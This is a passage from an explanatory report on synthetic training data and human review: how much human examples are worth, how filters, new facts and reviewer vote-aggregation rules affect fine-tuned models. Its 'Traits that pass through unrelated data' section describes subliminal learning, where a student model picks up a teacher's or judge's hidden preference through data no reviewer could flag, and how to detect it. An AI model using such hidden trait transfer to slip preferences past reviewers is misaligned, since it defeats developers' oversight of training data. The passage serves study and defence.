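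Form does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. When Ashok and May trained on two of the claim datasets and tested on a third, accuracy still fell as the synthetic share rose, for example from 83.0 to 76.0 percent on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia. But the decline was steady, and a small amount of human data had no outsized effect. The first 125 human examples therefore seem to help most when they come from the same source as the test data. For Alder Freight, the equivalent would be 125 real employee questions, answered the way the personnel department answers them.

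### How many synthetic examples a human one is worth

To put a number on this, Ashok and May trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

y = a₀ + a₁ log(x)

Here x is the number of synthetic examples, y is the score, and a₀ and a₁ are constants for each dataset. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and measured the new score, y*. Solving the equation for x gives the number of synthetic examples that would produce the same score, exp((y* − a₀)/a₁).

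| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones (mean) | Median | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 |

On WANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, a human example was worth about 88 synthetic ones, so human examples are better value if each costs less than 88 synthetic ones. The paper gives a ratio of 73 and states it backwards, as if the synthetic example were the more expensive one. On FEVER, the median value of a human example was little more than one synthetic example, because scores soon stopped rising with any kind of data.

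Because these estimates use an exponential, a small error in the measured score becomes a large error in the number of examples. Ashok and May advise against taking the FairyTaleQA figures literally.

The experiment compares human-written examples with unreviewed synthetic ones, so it does not test whether human review can make synthetic examples as useful as human ones. WANLI comes closest to testing this, because its "human" examples began as GPT-3 output, which crowd workers revised and labelled. The 88-to-one ratio therefore compares human-corrected machine text with uncorrected machine text. But WANLI was also built with different prompts and an automatic filter, and the test examples came from the same process, so the ratio cannot be credited to the crowd workers alone.

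### Other generators and equal budgets

Ashok and May repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generators, and scores again fell when the synthetic share went from 95 to 100 percent. With only 1,000 training examples, the results became erratic.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, also found real data better. They generated datasets with seven levels of variety for answering questions about long texts and for completing short stories, and compared them with real datasets of about the same size. Models trained only on generated data always did worse, though more variety narrowed the gap. When real examples were scarce, though, adding moderately varied generated ones could improve a model. They measured performance by test loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the answers in the real data.

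In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal budgets on human and synthetic preference pairs. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, based on a 2022 report of crowd workers' prices, and that a synthetic pair cost one or two cents. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 of the cheaper synthetic pairs. An open model with 8 billion parameters wrote the synthetic prompts and replies, and a larger one judged each pair 32 times in random order.

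They trained three open models and counted how often a model judge preferred each model's reply to a reference reply. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic pairs did at least as well as human ones on general helpfulness. Human pairs overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summaries, human pairs never overtook the best synthetic result. Small amounts of human data could also lower the win rate. Qwen 2.5's win rate on summaries fell from 41 to 20 percent after training on 230 human pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

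Mixing human and synthetic pairs did not help either. For Llama 3.1 on summaries, mixtures costing $13,000 gave win rates of 52 to 56 percent, compared with 59 percent for human pairs alone and 72 percent for the best synthetic set.

These results seem to contradict those of Ashok and May, but the tests differ. Ashok and May scored answers against what human annotators had written, which rewards a model for learning the annotators' habits. Banerjee and colleagues used a model judge, which might favour generated prose, but they checked it on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as those two agreed with each other.

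Prices can also reverse the conclusion from WANLI. At $1.30 per human example and one cent per synthetic example, 200 human examples cost $260, while the 17,671 synthetic examples that match them cost about $180. The comparison is rough because these prices are for preference pairs, but human examples are not clearly the better value, even though each one matches about 88 synthetic ones.

Even in November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues used a small generator, because they wanted open models whose costs they could measure exactly. Gains from synthetic data levelled off after a few hundred dollars of spending, which they attribute to the data's quality. A stronger generator might allow larger gains.

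### What strict filters do to the trained model

The programmers who inspected unit tests for Gureja and colleagues found that generated tests rejected a lot of good code. The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere on solutions that the tests accepted. Each run used 70,000 of these solutions and the same 70,000 public examples. The team measured pass@1, the share of new problems a model solves on its first attempt.

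Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised pass@1 by 3 points. Requiring three or four lowered it again, although every training set was the same size. The extra tests had removed many of the hard problems, which were valuable for training. In a separate comparison, a training set with 40 percent hard problems and 20 percent easy ones beat the reverse mixture by 6 points.

Better tests helped more than additional ones. When the generator wrote tests for unusual inputs instead of simple tests, pass@1 rose by 3 points. Tests designed to distinguish between competing solutions added another point. For most programming languages, the best results came from requiring solutions to pass 60 to 80 percent of their tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the requirement from 100 to 70 percent helped only with the better tests. The score rose by a point with the tests for unusual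 inputs and fell by half a point with the simple ones.

Correctness still mattered. Gureja and colleagues had one passing and one failing solution for each of 41,000 problems, and the model trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher than the one trained on the failing solutions. That gap is modest, given that the passing solutions met 85 percent of their tests on average and the failing ones met 5 percent. All the models had also trained on the public examples, which probably reduced the harm from the failing solutions.

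A code solution that fails one test in five may be right, because the test may be wrong. Even a flawed program can contain useful techniques for a model to learn, but an answer about a leave policy that gives the wrong deadline is of little use. The loss of hard cases does carry over from code to a leave policy, where the hard cases are the exceptions.

On other tasks, the benefit of filtering ranges from clear to none. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a pipeline for questions about images. Removing the filter lowered exact matches from 63.3 to 58.8 percent on one test, but only from 73.0 to 72.2 percent on another. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), training on 4,000 examples picked by a model judge worked about as well as training on the full set, which was more than twice as large, but no filtered set worked better than the full one.

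*Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (2024) reports that keeping only verified answers to database questions helped little compared with enlarging the dataset. The generator got only about 10 percent of the answers wrong, so the filter had few errors to remove. This agrees with the theory of Feng and colleagues, since the unfiltered error rate was already far below the breakdown point.

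A larger training set does not guarantee a higher score either. In the mathematics results collected by Dohmatob and colleagues, a model trained on 10,000 examples scored 52.1 percent on the hardest competition questions, while one trained on 114,000 examples from a particular collection scored 47.9 percent.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

If people can check only a small part of a dataset, the choice of examples matters a great deal. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used human labels only for the preference pairs that a model judge had probably marked wrongly. Their method works as follows:

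1. GPT-4o marks the winner in every pair.
2. A scoring model trains on these marks and then scores the same pairs. Usually the marked winner gets the higher score.
3. In some pairs the marked winner scores far lower, so the mark contradicts the pattern in the rest. The program reverses these marks.
4. People label a batch of the next most doubtful pairs.
5. The scoring model trains again on the human labels, repeated several times to give them weight, and on the machine marks that look safe. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat for several rounds.

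Xu and colleagues used the finished scoring model to score all the pairs, then trained language models on the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' replies with those of a model without preference training.

| Source of the marks | Win rate on conversations | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
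| GPT-4o, plus human labels for the 6–7% chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Correcting randomly chosen labels helped a little, and correcting targeted ones helped about three to five times as much. The targeted version beat fully human labels by 2 points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving out noisy pairs, though a lead that small may be due to chance. Without any human labels, repeating the process brought almost no improvement, so the gain did not come from the scoring model cleaning up GPT-4o's errors.

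The method detects marks that contradict the others, so it can miss an error that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o nearly always preferred "By 31 March" to the longer answer with the parental-leave exception, the scoring model would learn the same preference, and these pairs would look safe. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the safe-looking pairs, less than 0.1 percent of the data. This check would reveal that a judge was getting the whole task wrong, but would probably miss an error about a single rule.

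### The missing comparison

The clearest test of human review would be to train the same model on three versions of one generated dataset: unreviewed, filtered by a model, and reviewed by people. A search of research preprints found no such test.

*Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (2023) used GPT-3 to write short texts for eight classification tasks, such as telling formal sentences from informal ones, and then trained BERT, a small older language model, on them. Settings that made the texts more varied also led to more mislabeled texts. Correcting all the labels in the most varied sets raised BERT's accuracy by 14.4 points. Removing texts that fitted none of the labels had no consistent effect, possibly because it also removed useful borderline cases.

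However, no person corrected those labels. On most tasks, a classifier trained on human-labelled data did so instead, and a tired or hurried person would make different mistakes from the classifier's. To decide which texts to remove, one of the researchers judged 360 texts per task, and a simple program extended these judgments to the rest.

Whether reviewers correct or remove flawed examples could matter more for documents than for sentence labels. If a reviewer at Alder Freight rejects a question and answer about parental leave because the answer omits an exception, the subject becomes rarer in the dataset, whereas adding the exception keeps the question in.

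### Correct examples that lead to false answers

A training example can be true, grounded and well written and still make a model worse. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied training on facts that are new to the model. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, 170 times each, varying the sample questions in the prompt. They counted a fact as new if the model never gave the right answer.

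They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of new facts. The model learned to answer the familiar questions quickly and the new ones slowly. As it learned the new ones, it began to get other questions wrong. When the training set contained only new facts, accuracy on test questions that the original model had answered correctly every time fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the data.

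A simple formula described the test results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of familiar facts that the model has learned to answer, u is the corresponding share for new facts, and accuracy is in percent. If half the training set is familiar and half is new, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6 percent when the model has learned only the familiar half, and 36.4 percent when it has learned both. Learning the new facts also lowered accuracy on questions of a different type from those in the training set.

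Gekhman and colleagues tested three remedies: stopping early, removing the new facts, and changing the answers for those facts to "I don't know". With the changed answers, the model responded to 59 percent of the test questions and got 62 percent of those right. It therefore answered about 36 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 43 percent for ordinary training stopped at the best point, but it gave fewer false answers.

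None of these remedies suits an organisation that wants a model to learn its documents. Almost every fact in Alder Freight's handbook, for example, is new to the model, and the training is meant to teach those facts. Reviewers also cannot detect the problem by reading the data, because it depends on what the model could answer before training. The drop in general test scores in the Wnuan project may have had the same cause.

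The 2024 experiment used one model, but later work repeated the finding. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others, and that adding old facts to the training data only partly prevented this. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of familiar and new facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93 percent and then fell by about 15 points, but it stayed high when they left out the new facts.

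Kaplan and colleagues also found a remedy that lets the model learn the new facts. They first train on familiar facts for one pass, so that the model learns the format of the answers, and freeze a copy. Training then continues on all the facts with an added penalty:

L = L(task) + λ·L(distill)

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second measures how far the model's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, accuracy on familiar facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

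The cause seems to be interference between similar names. When the researchers taught a model invented facts about places with realistic names, such as a fictional "Bergadena" in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities. When the names were random codes instead, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If the same holds for companies, training on the policies of Alder Freight could cause false answers about other freight companies. A developer can check for this by asking the model about those companies before and after fine-tuning.

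### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it. An instruction tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the rest without seeing the instruction, and then names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

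No reviewer could detect the preference for cats in those numbers, and taking a vote among many reviewers would not help. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a developer who suspects a particular preference may test for the wrong trait.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the original finding as requiring the teacher and student to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent in that case, but that recent work achieved transfer between different models by using prompts on a broad range of subjects. Question-answer pairs about a whole archive cover a much broader range of subjects than lists of numbers.

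Nief and colleagues found further limits. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of weights W₀, the corrected matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where A and B are two much smaller matrices, the rank r sets how complex the correction can be, and α sets its size. The effect was strongest at middling ranks. Before training, Qwen 2.5 mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 1.2 percent at rank 1, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

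The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. The 50.4 percent came from using Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing. Without that prompt in testing, the figure was 12.9 percent. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred, and Llama 3.1 did not show the effect at all.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile, but the conditions under which they found it are common. Developers often use LoRA because it needs less compute, as Ashok and May did, and usually keep the same system prompt throughout. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains its models, so the experiments on open models don't show whether the same limits apply there.

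A model judge can pass a trait to a student without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, scored by a judge with a hidden preference, and picked up that preference through the scores. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different base model, so using a judge from another model family, which already helps against favouritism, may also reduce this risk.

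Developers can look for hidden traits by examining the trained model as well as by reading the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that identifies them from the changes LoRA made to the student's weights, without using that data. A developer can also question the trained model directly, as long as the test uses the same system prompt as the training.

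## How reviewers' votes are combined

When several reviewers judge the same example, a team needs a rule for turning their votes into one decision. How well any rule works depends on how accurate the reviewers are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Majority, unanimous and weighted voting

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 question-answer pairs about Alder Freight and 300 of them are wrong. Each reviewer accepts 90 percent of the correct pairs (φ = 0.9) and 40 percent of the wrong ones (ψ = 0.4). A single reviewer accepts 630 correct pairs and 120 wrong ones, so 16 percent of the accepted pairs are wrong.

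Now let three reviewers judge every pair, and let their mistakes be independent. If each accepts a pair with probability q, the probability that at least two of them accept it is

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

A majority vote of three reviewers accepts a correct pair with probability 0.972 and a wrong one with probability 0.352. It keeps 680 correct pairs and 106 wrong ones, so the share of errors falls only to 13.4 percent. If all three have to accept, the probability is q³, where q is the probability that a single reviewer accepts the pair. The team then keeps 510 correct pairs and 19 wrong ones, which lowers the error share to 3.6 percent but keeps only 53 percent of all pairs.

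Majority voting helps so little here because it keeps pairs that two reviewers accept and one rejects. Only 66 percent of those pairs are correct, compared with 70 percent of all pairs before review. These reviewers seldom reject a correct pair but often accept a wrong one, so a rejection is much stronger evidence that a pair is wrong than an acceptance is that it is correct.

Weighted voting takes this into account. It starts from the odds that an unreviewed pair is correct, (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of wrong pairs. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by that reviewer's φ/ψ, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − φ)/(1 − ψ). Suppose two of the reviewers above accept a pair, and a lawyer with φ = 0.95 and ψ = 0.1 rejects it:

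(0.7/0.3) × (0.9/0.4)² × (0.05/0.9) ≈ 0.66

Odds of 0.66 mean a 40 percent chance that the pair is correct, so the weighted vote rejects a pair that a simple majority would accept. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided that the rates are accurate and the voters err independently.

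### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers' votes are independent if one reviewer accepting a wrong pair makes the others no more likely to accept it. They are not independent if some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the wrong pairs contain an obvious error, which each reviewer accepts 10 percent of the time, and the other half contain a plausible one, such as a missing exception, which each reviewer accepts 70 percent of the time. The average ψ is still 0.4, but a majority of three now accepts 2.8 percent of the obvious errors and 78.4 percent of the plausible ones. Overall, the majority accepts about 41 percent of the wrong pairs, which is almost the same as the 40 percent a single reviewer would accept.

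| Rule | Correct pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted, independent mistakes | Errors among accepted pairs | Wrong pairs accepted, half of them plausible | Errors among accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 40% | 16.0% | 40% | 16.0% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 35% | 13.4% | 41% | 15.2% |
| Majority of nine | 99.9% | 27% | 10.3% | 45% | 16.2% |
| All of three | 73% | 6% | 3.6% | 17% | 9.2% |

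Subtracting a single reviewer's acceptance rate from that of a majority of three shows when voting does harm:

(3q² − 2q³) − q = q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

The result is positive whenever q is above one half. A majority vote is therefore more likely than a single reviewer to accept a wrong pair if its error fools most reviewers, and enlarging the panel makes this more likely. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, adding independent voters makes the majority more reliable if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. Requiring unanimity never accepts more errors than one reviewer does, but it still accepts plausible errors more often than obvious ones.

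Panels of model judges have this problem to a marked degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how far the judges' errors coincided and converted this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

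The panel had nine judges (k = 9), and the average correlation between the errors of two judges (ρ) was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Its majority was right 72 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 percent of cases, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

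Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that ten human votes are equivalent to four to six independent ones. That estimate comes from pooled votes, so it leaves out any habits that particular annotators share. Some of the sentences were also ambiguous, and for those the majority vote of 100 people is a doubtful standard of correctness.

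### Estimating reliability without known answers

Weighted voting requires each reviewer's φ and ψ. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate them without checked answers, for recovering patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). *DAiSEE* (2016), a paper on labelling video clips, sets out the method in four steps, which for accept-or-reject votes come to this:

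1. Guess which examples are correct, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each reviewer's φ and ψ.
3. Use these rates in a weighted vote to revise the guesses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose three reviewers judge nine pairs.

| Pairs | Ana | Ben | Carla | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Correct |
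| 3 and 4 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Correct |
| 5 and 6 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Wrong |
| 7 and 8 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Wrong |
| 9 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Correct |

The majority marks five pairs as correct. Ana accepted four of these five and none of the other four, so her φ is 0.8 and her ψ is 0. Ben and Carla each accepted three of the five and two of the four, which gives φ = 0.6 and ψ = 0.5, little better than guessing. For pair 9, the odds of being correct are now

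(5/4) × (0.2/1) × (0.6/0.5)² = 0.36

or a probability of about 26 percent. The method therefore sides with Ana and marks pair 9 as wrong. In the next round her record is perfect, and the verdicts stop changing. The full method carries the 26 percent forward instead of a flat verdict, and programs usually avoid rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which nine pairs are far too little evidence.

The calculation doesn't check any vote against the leave policy. Ana's votes count for more because Ben and Carla rarely agree with each other. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) aptly calls the method "a popularity contest for labels". Suppose instead that all three reviewers accept four pairs and reject two, and that three further pairs omit the parental-leave exception. Ana rejects those three, while Ben and Carla accept them. The majority marks seven pairs as correct, so Ben and Carla appear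 to make no errors and Ana's φ drops to 0.57. Further rounds repeat the mistake and penalise Ana, the only reviewer who read the whole policy.

In Kohli's test on real votes, Dawid-Skene lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 70.7 percent on one dataset and raised it from 88.7 to 89.5 percent on another. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat every method of combining votes that gave stable results, although identifying that judge requires known answers. *AGORA* (2026) proposes an alternative for numerical ratings and reports that Dawid-Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. Both methods learn from the judges alone, so they inherit any bias that all the judges share.

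Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that a larger panel does not always solve the problem. In one of their cases, each judge is better than chance, but the judges sometimes all swing to the wrong verdict together. A method that assumes independence takes this for overwhelming evidence, and its error rate never falls to zero, however many judges vote. Their own method adds a term for each pair of judges:

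score = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j accepts and 0 otherwise, aⱼ is the weight of that judge's vote, and bⱼₖ adjusts the score when judges j and k both accept. The score starts at b₀, and a positive total means accept. With six model judges, this method outperformed the older ones at judging relevance, toxicity and summaries. It can give less weight to agreement between two judges who tend to err together, but it needs enough votes to estimate an adjustment for every pair, and nine judges make 36 pairs.

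### What agreement measures

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, whether or not they read the examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which the two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each voted at random with their usual acceptance rate. Suppose they both accept 85 of 100 examples, both reject 1, and split on 14, with each rejecting 7. They agree on 86 percent. But each accepts 92 percent, so they would agree on 85.3 percent by chance, and κ is only 0.05.

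Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is also about 0.05 in this example. It works with any number of reviewers and with missing votes, and on a rating scale it can treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

Neither measure takes the correct answer into account, so shared mistakes raise both. In the example with 300 wrong pairs, κ between two reviewers is 0.28 if their mistakes are independent and 0.42 if half of the errors are plausible. Agreement is higher in the second case, but a majority vote of three reviewers leaves more errors in the data. A low κ is still a sign of a problem, such as unclear instructions or a question without a single answer.

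### Merging rankings

Preference data often begin with reviewers ranking several answers, and their rankings can conflict. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer project that merged rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987.

Suppose seven reviewers rank three replies to the question about eight unused days of leave. Three of them choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. The method first counts every head-to-head contest:

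- A beats B by 5 votes to 2.
- B beats C by 5 votes to 2.
- C beats A by 4 votes to 3.

These results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. The ranked pairs method goes through the results from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts the first two and skips the third, which gives the order A, B, C.

A training set made from this ranking would include a preference pair in which A beats C, although four of the seven reviewers preferred C. The team can leave that pair out and keep the other two. With only three reviewers, as Kilcher and colleagues required, every contest in a circle among three replies ends 2 to 1, so the winner depends on how the program breaks ties.

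### Keeping the vote shares

A team can also skip the choice of a winner and train on the votes themselves. If a share s of the reviewers prefer the first answer, the loss from direct preference optimization becomes

L = −s log σ(d) − (1 − s) log σ(−d)

where d is β times the difference between how far training has raised the two answers' log-probabilities. With s = 1, this is the ordinary loss, which always rewards a larger d. With s = 0.75, the loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.75, or d ≈ 1.1, and training pushes d back down if it goes higher. A 3-to-1 vote therefore produces a mild preference in the model instead of an ever-stronger one. Using each vote as a separate training example has the same effect.

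Whether using vote shares is an improvement depends on why the reviewers disagreed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement: poor instructions or careless work, ambiguous text, and differences in perspective. Vote shares preserve disagreement from all three, so they also retain errors caused by careless work.

When reviewers disagree about which answer is better, taste seems to be a more common cause than error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same answers. Reviewers clearly disagreed on 39 percent of pairs in one (κ = 0.27) and 24 percent in the other (κ = 0.39). In a sample of the disputed pairs, length was a factor in about 40 percent, while factual or other errors were a factor in 14 percent in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. A disagreement could have several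 causes, and the people who classified the causes agreed only moderately (κ just under 0.6). Scoring models trained on majority labels favoured one answer about as strongly when reviewers had split as when they had agreed.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three replies to a prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79 percent of the 107 prompts, more than one reply had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard replies that most raters accepted. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But the raters accepted 65 percent of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would still have given about 80 percent of prompts more than one majority-approved reply. The 79 percent figure is therefore not enough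 to distinguish legitimate alternatives from lenient rating. The raters' written reasons are better evidence.

Training experiments have produced different results on how much vote shares help. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. A toxicity score fell by 0.242 when they used every rating, by 0.229 with average ratings, by 0.158 with the majority label, and by 0.039 when they kept only unanimous cases. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of the replies, so the unanimous set was much smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

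Two studies of abusive language found less benefit from training on vote shares. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that models trained this way still did worse on disputed posts, where about 70 percent of their predictions matched the majority. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), training on vote shares did more to change which Arabic comments a model and the annotators agreed on than to increase how often they agreed.

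*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people regularly disagree, the spread of their votes is a better training target than any single vote. This is reasonable when reviewers are judging the tone of a reply about leave, but not when they are checking a deadline, because a 2-to-1 vote then means that someone misread the policy.

### Hidden test questions

Hidden test questions let the team compare reviewers with known answers instead of with one another. The team mixes a few examples whose answers are already settled into the normal work and calculates each reviewer's φ and ψ from them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a reviewer provides, or 20 for 400 labels. Twenty questions are enough to identify someone who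 guesses, but too few to measure ψ precisely. If ten of the 20 are wrong pairs and a reviewer accepts four of them, the 95 percent interval for ψ runs from 17 to 69 percent.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify them collectively and answer only those carefully. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes workers whose behaviour suggested they were using clues in the video files' metadata. People who passed the old test questions rated a lightly compressed video −1.9 on average relative to the original, although the two should have looked the same. With new questions that lacked such clues, 38.8 percent of submissions were rejected and the average rose to −0.1.

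Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that test questions need answers that are certain and should look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 paid annotators, they compared ordinary preference pairs with a clear winner to pairs containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Passing the ordinary-looking questions was a better sign of accuracy on the remaining work. However, the team chose the ordinary-looking questions by how certain a scoring model was of the winner, which favours easy ones.

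Easy test questions make reviewers look better than they are. If Alder Freight tested its reviewers only on obvious errors, it would measure a ψ of 0.1 when the true average was 0.4. Some test questions should therefore omit an exception, so that the document makes the right verdict certain but a hurried reader can still miss the omission.

### Sending disputed examples to more reviewers

When verdicts are decided by a majority of three, the third reviewer needs to review only the pairs on which the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the result when they agree. In the example with plausible errors, the first two reviewers disagree on 216 of the 1,000 pairs, so the team reaches the same verdicts with 2,216 reviews instead of 3,000.

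It could also send those 216 pairs to an expert. Even if the expert makes no mistakes, 75 wrong pairs remain, because both reviewers accepted them and the expert never saw them. The final set has 768 pairs, and 9.8 percent of them are wrong. Requiring three acceptances leaves a similar share of errors, 9.2 percent, but keeps only 562 pairs, so escalation saves many good examples. The expert should also read a random sample of the 642 pairs that both reviewers accepted. Nearly 12 percent of those are wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain about six errors, enough to show that the reviewers miss some of the same errors.

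Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a program that chooses the next check by weighing the cost of checking against the cost of errors. When reviewers agree, the program tracks two explanations: the label may be right, or a shared bias may be leading everyone to accept a wrong one. Asking another person whether the label is right can leave both explanations equally likely, so the program can instead ask for a fresh label, send the example to an arbiter, or stop. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking the two explanations together lowered the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65 percent, compared with tracking them separately. The gain is small, and the method assumes that the team already knows how often each kind of check fails.

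For a question about leave, asking for a fresh label amounts to a round-trip check with a person in place of the second model.

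## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

A person who answers a question using only the leave policy can't copy the generator's mistake. In most review, however, the reviewer sees what a model wrote before deciding whether to accept it. The model's suggestion can pull the reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

### Labelling with a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this pull in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. Most of the work concerned 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about vaccines and health services during the pandemic. Annotators chose which of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", applied to each quotation. Five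 people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

One group worked unaided. Three groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, as plain text below the quotation, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. A fifth group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1.

| Suggestions | Seconds per quotation | Share of the suggested labels that at least three of five people chose |
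|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 40% of GPT-4's labels, which this group never saw |
| GPT-4, plain text | 78.0 | 81–87% in all three GPT-4 groups |
| GPT-4, text marked as AI | 78.8 | (as above) |
| GPT-4, highlighted in the form | 66.2 | (as above) |
| Llama 3.1, plain text | 91.1 | 65% |

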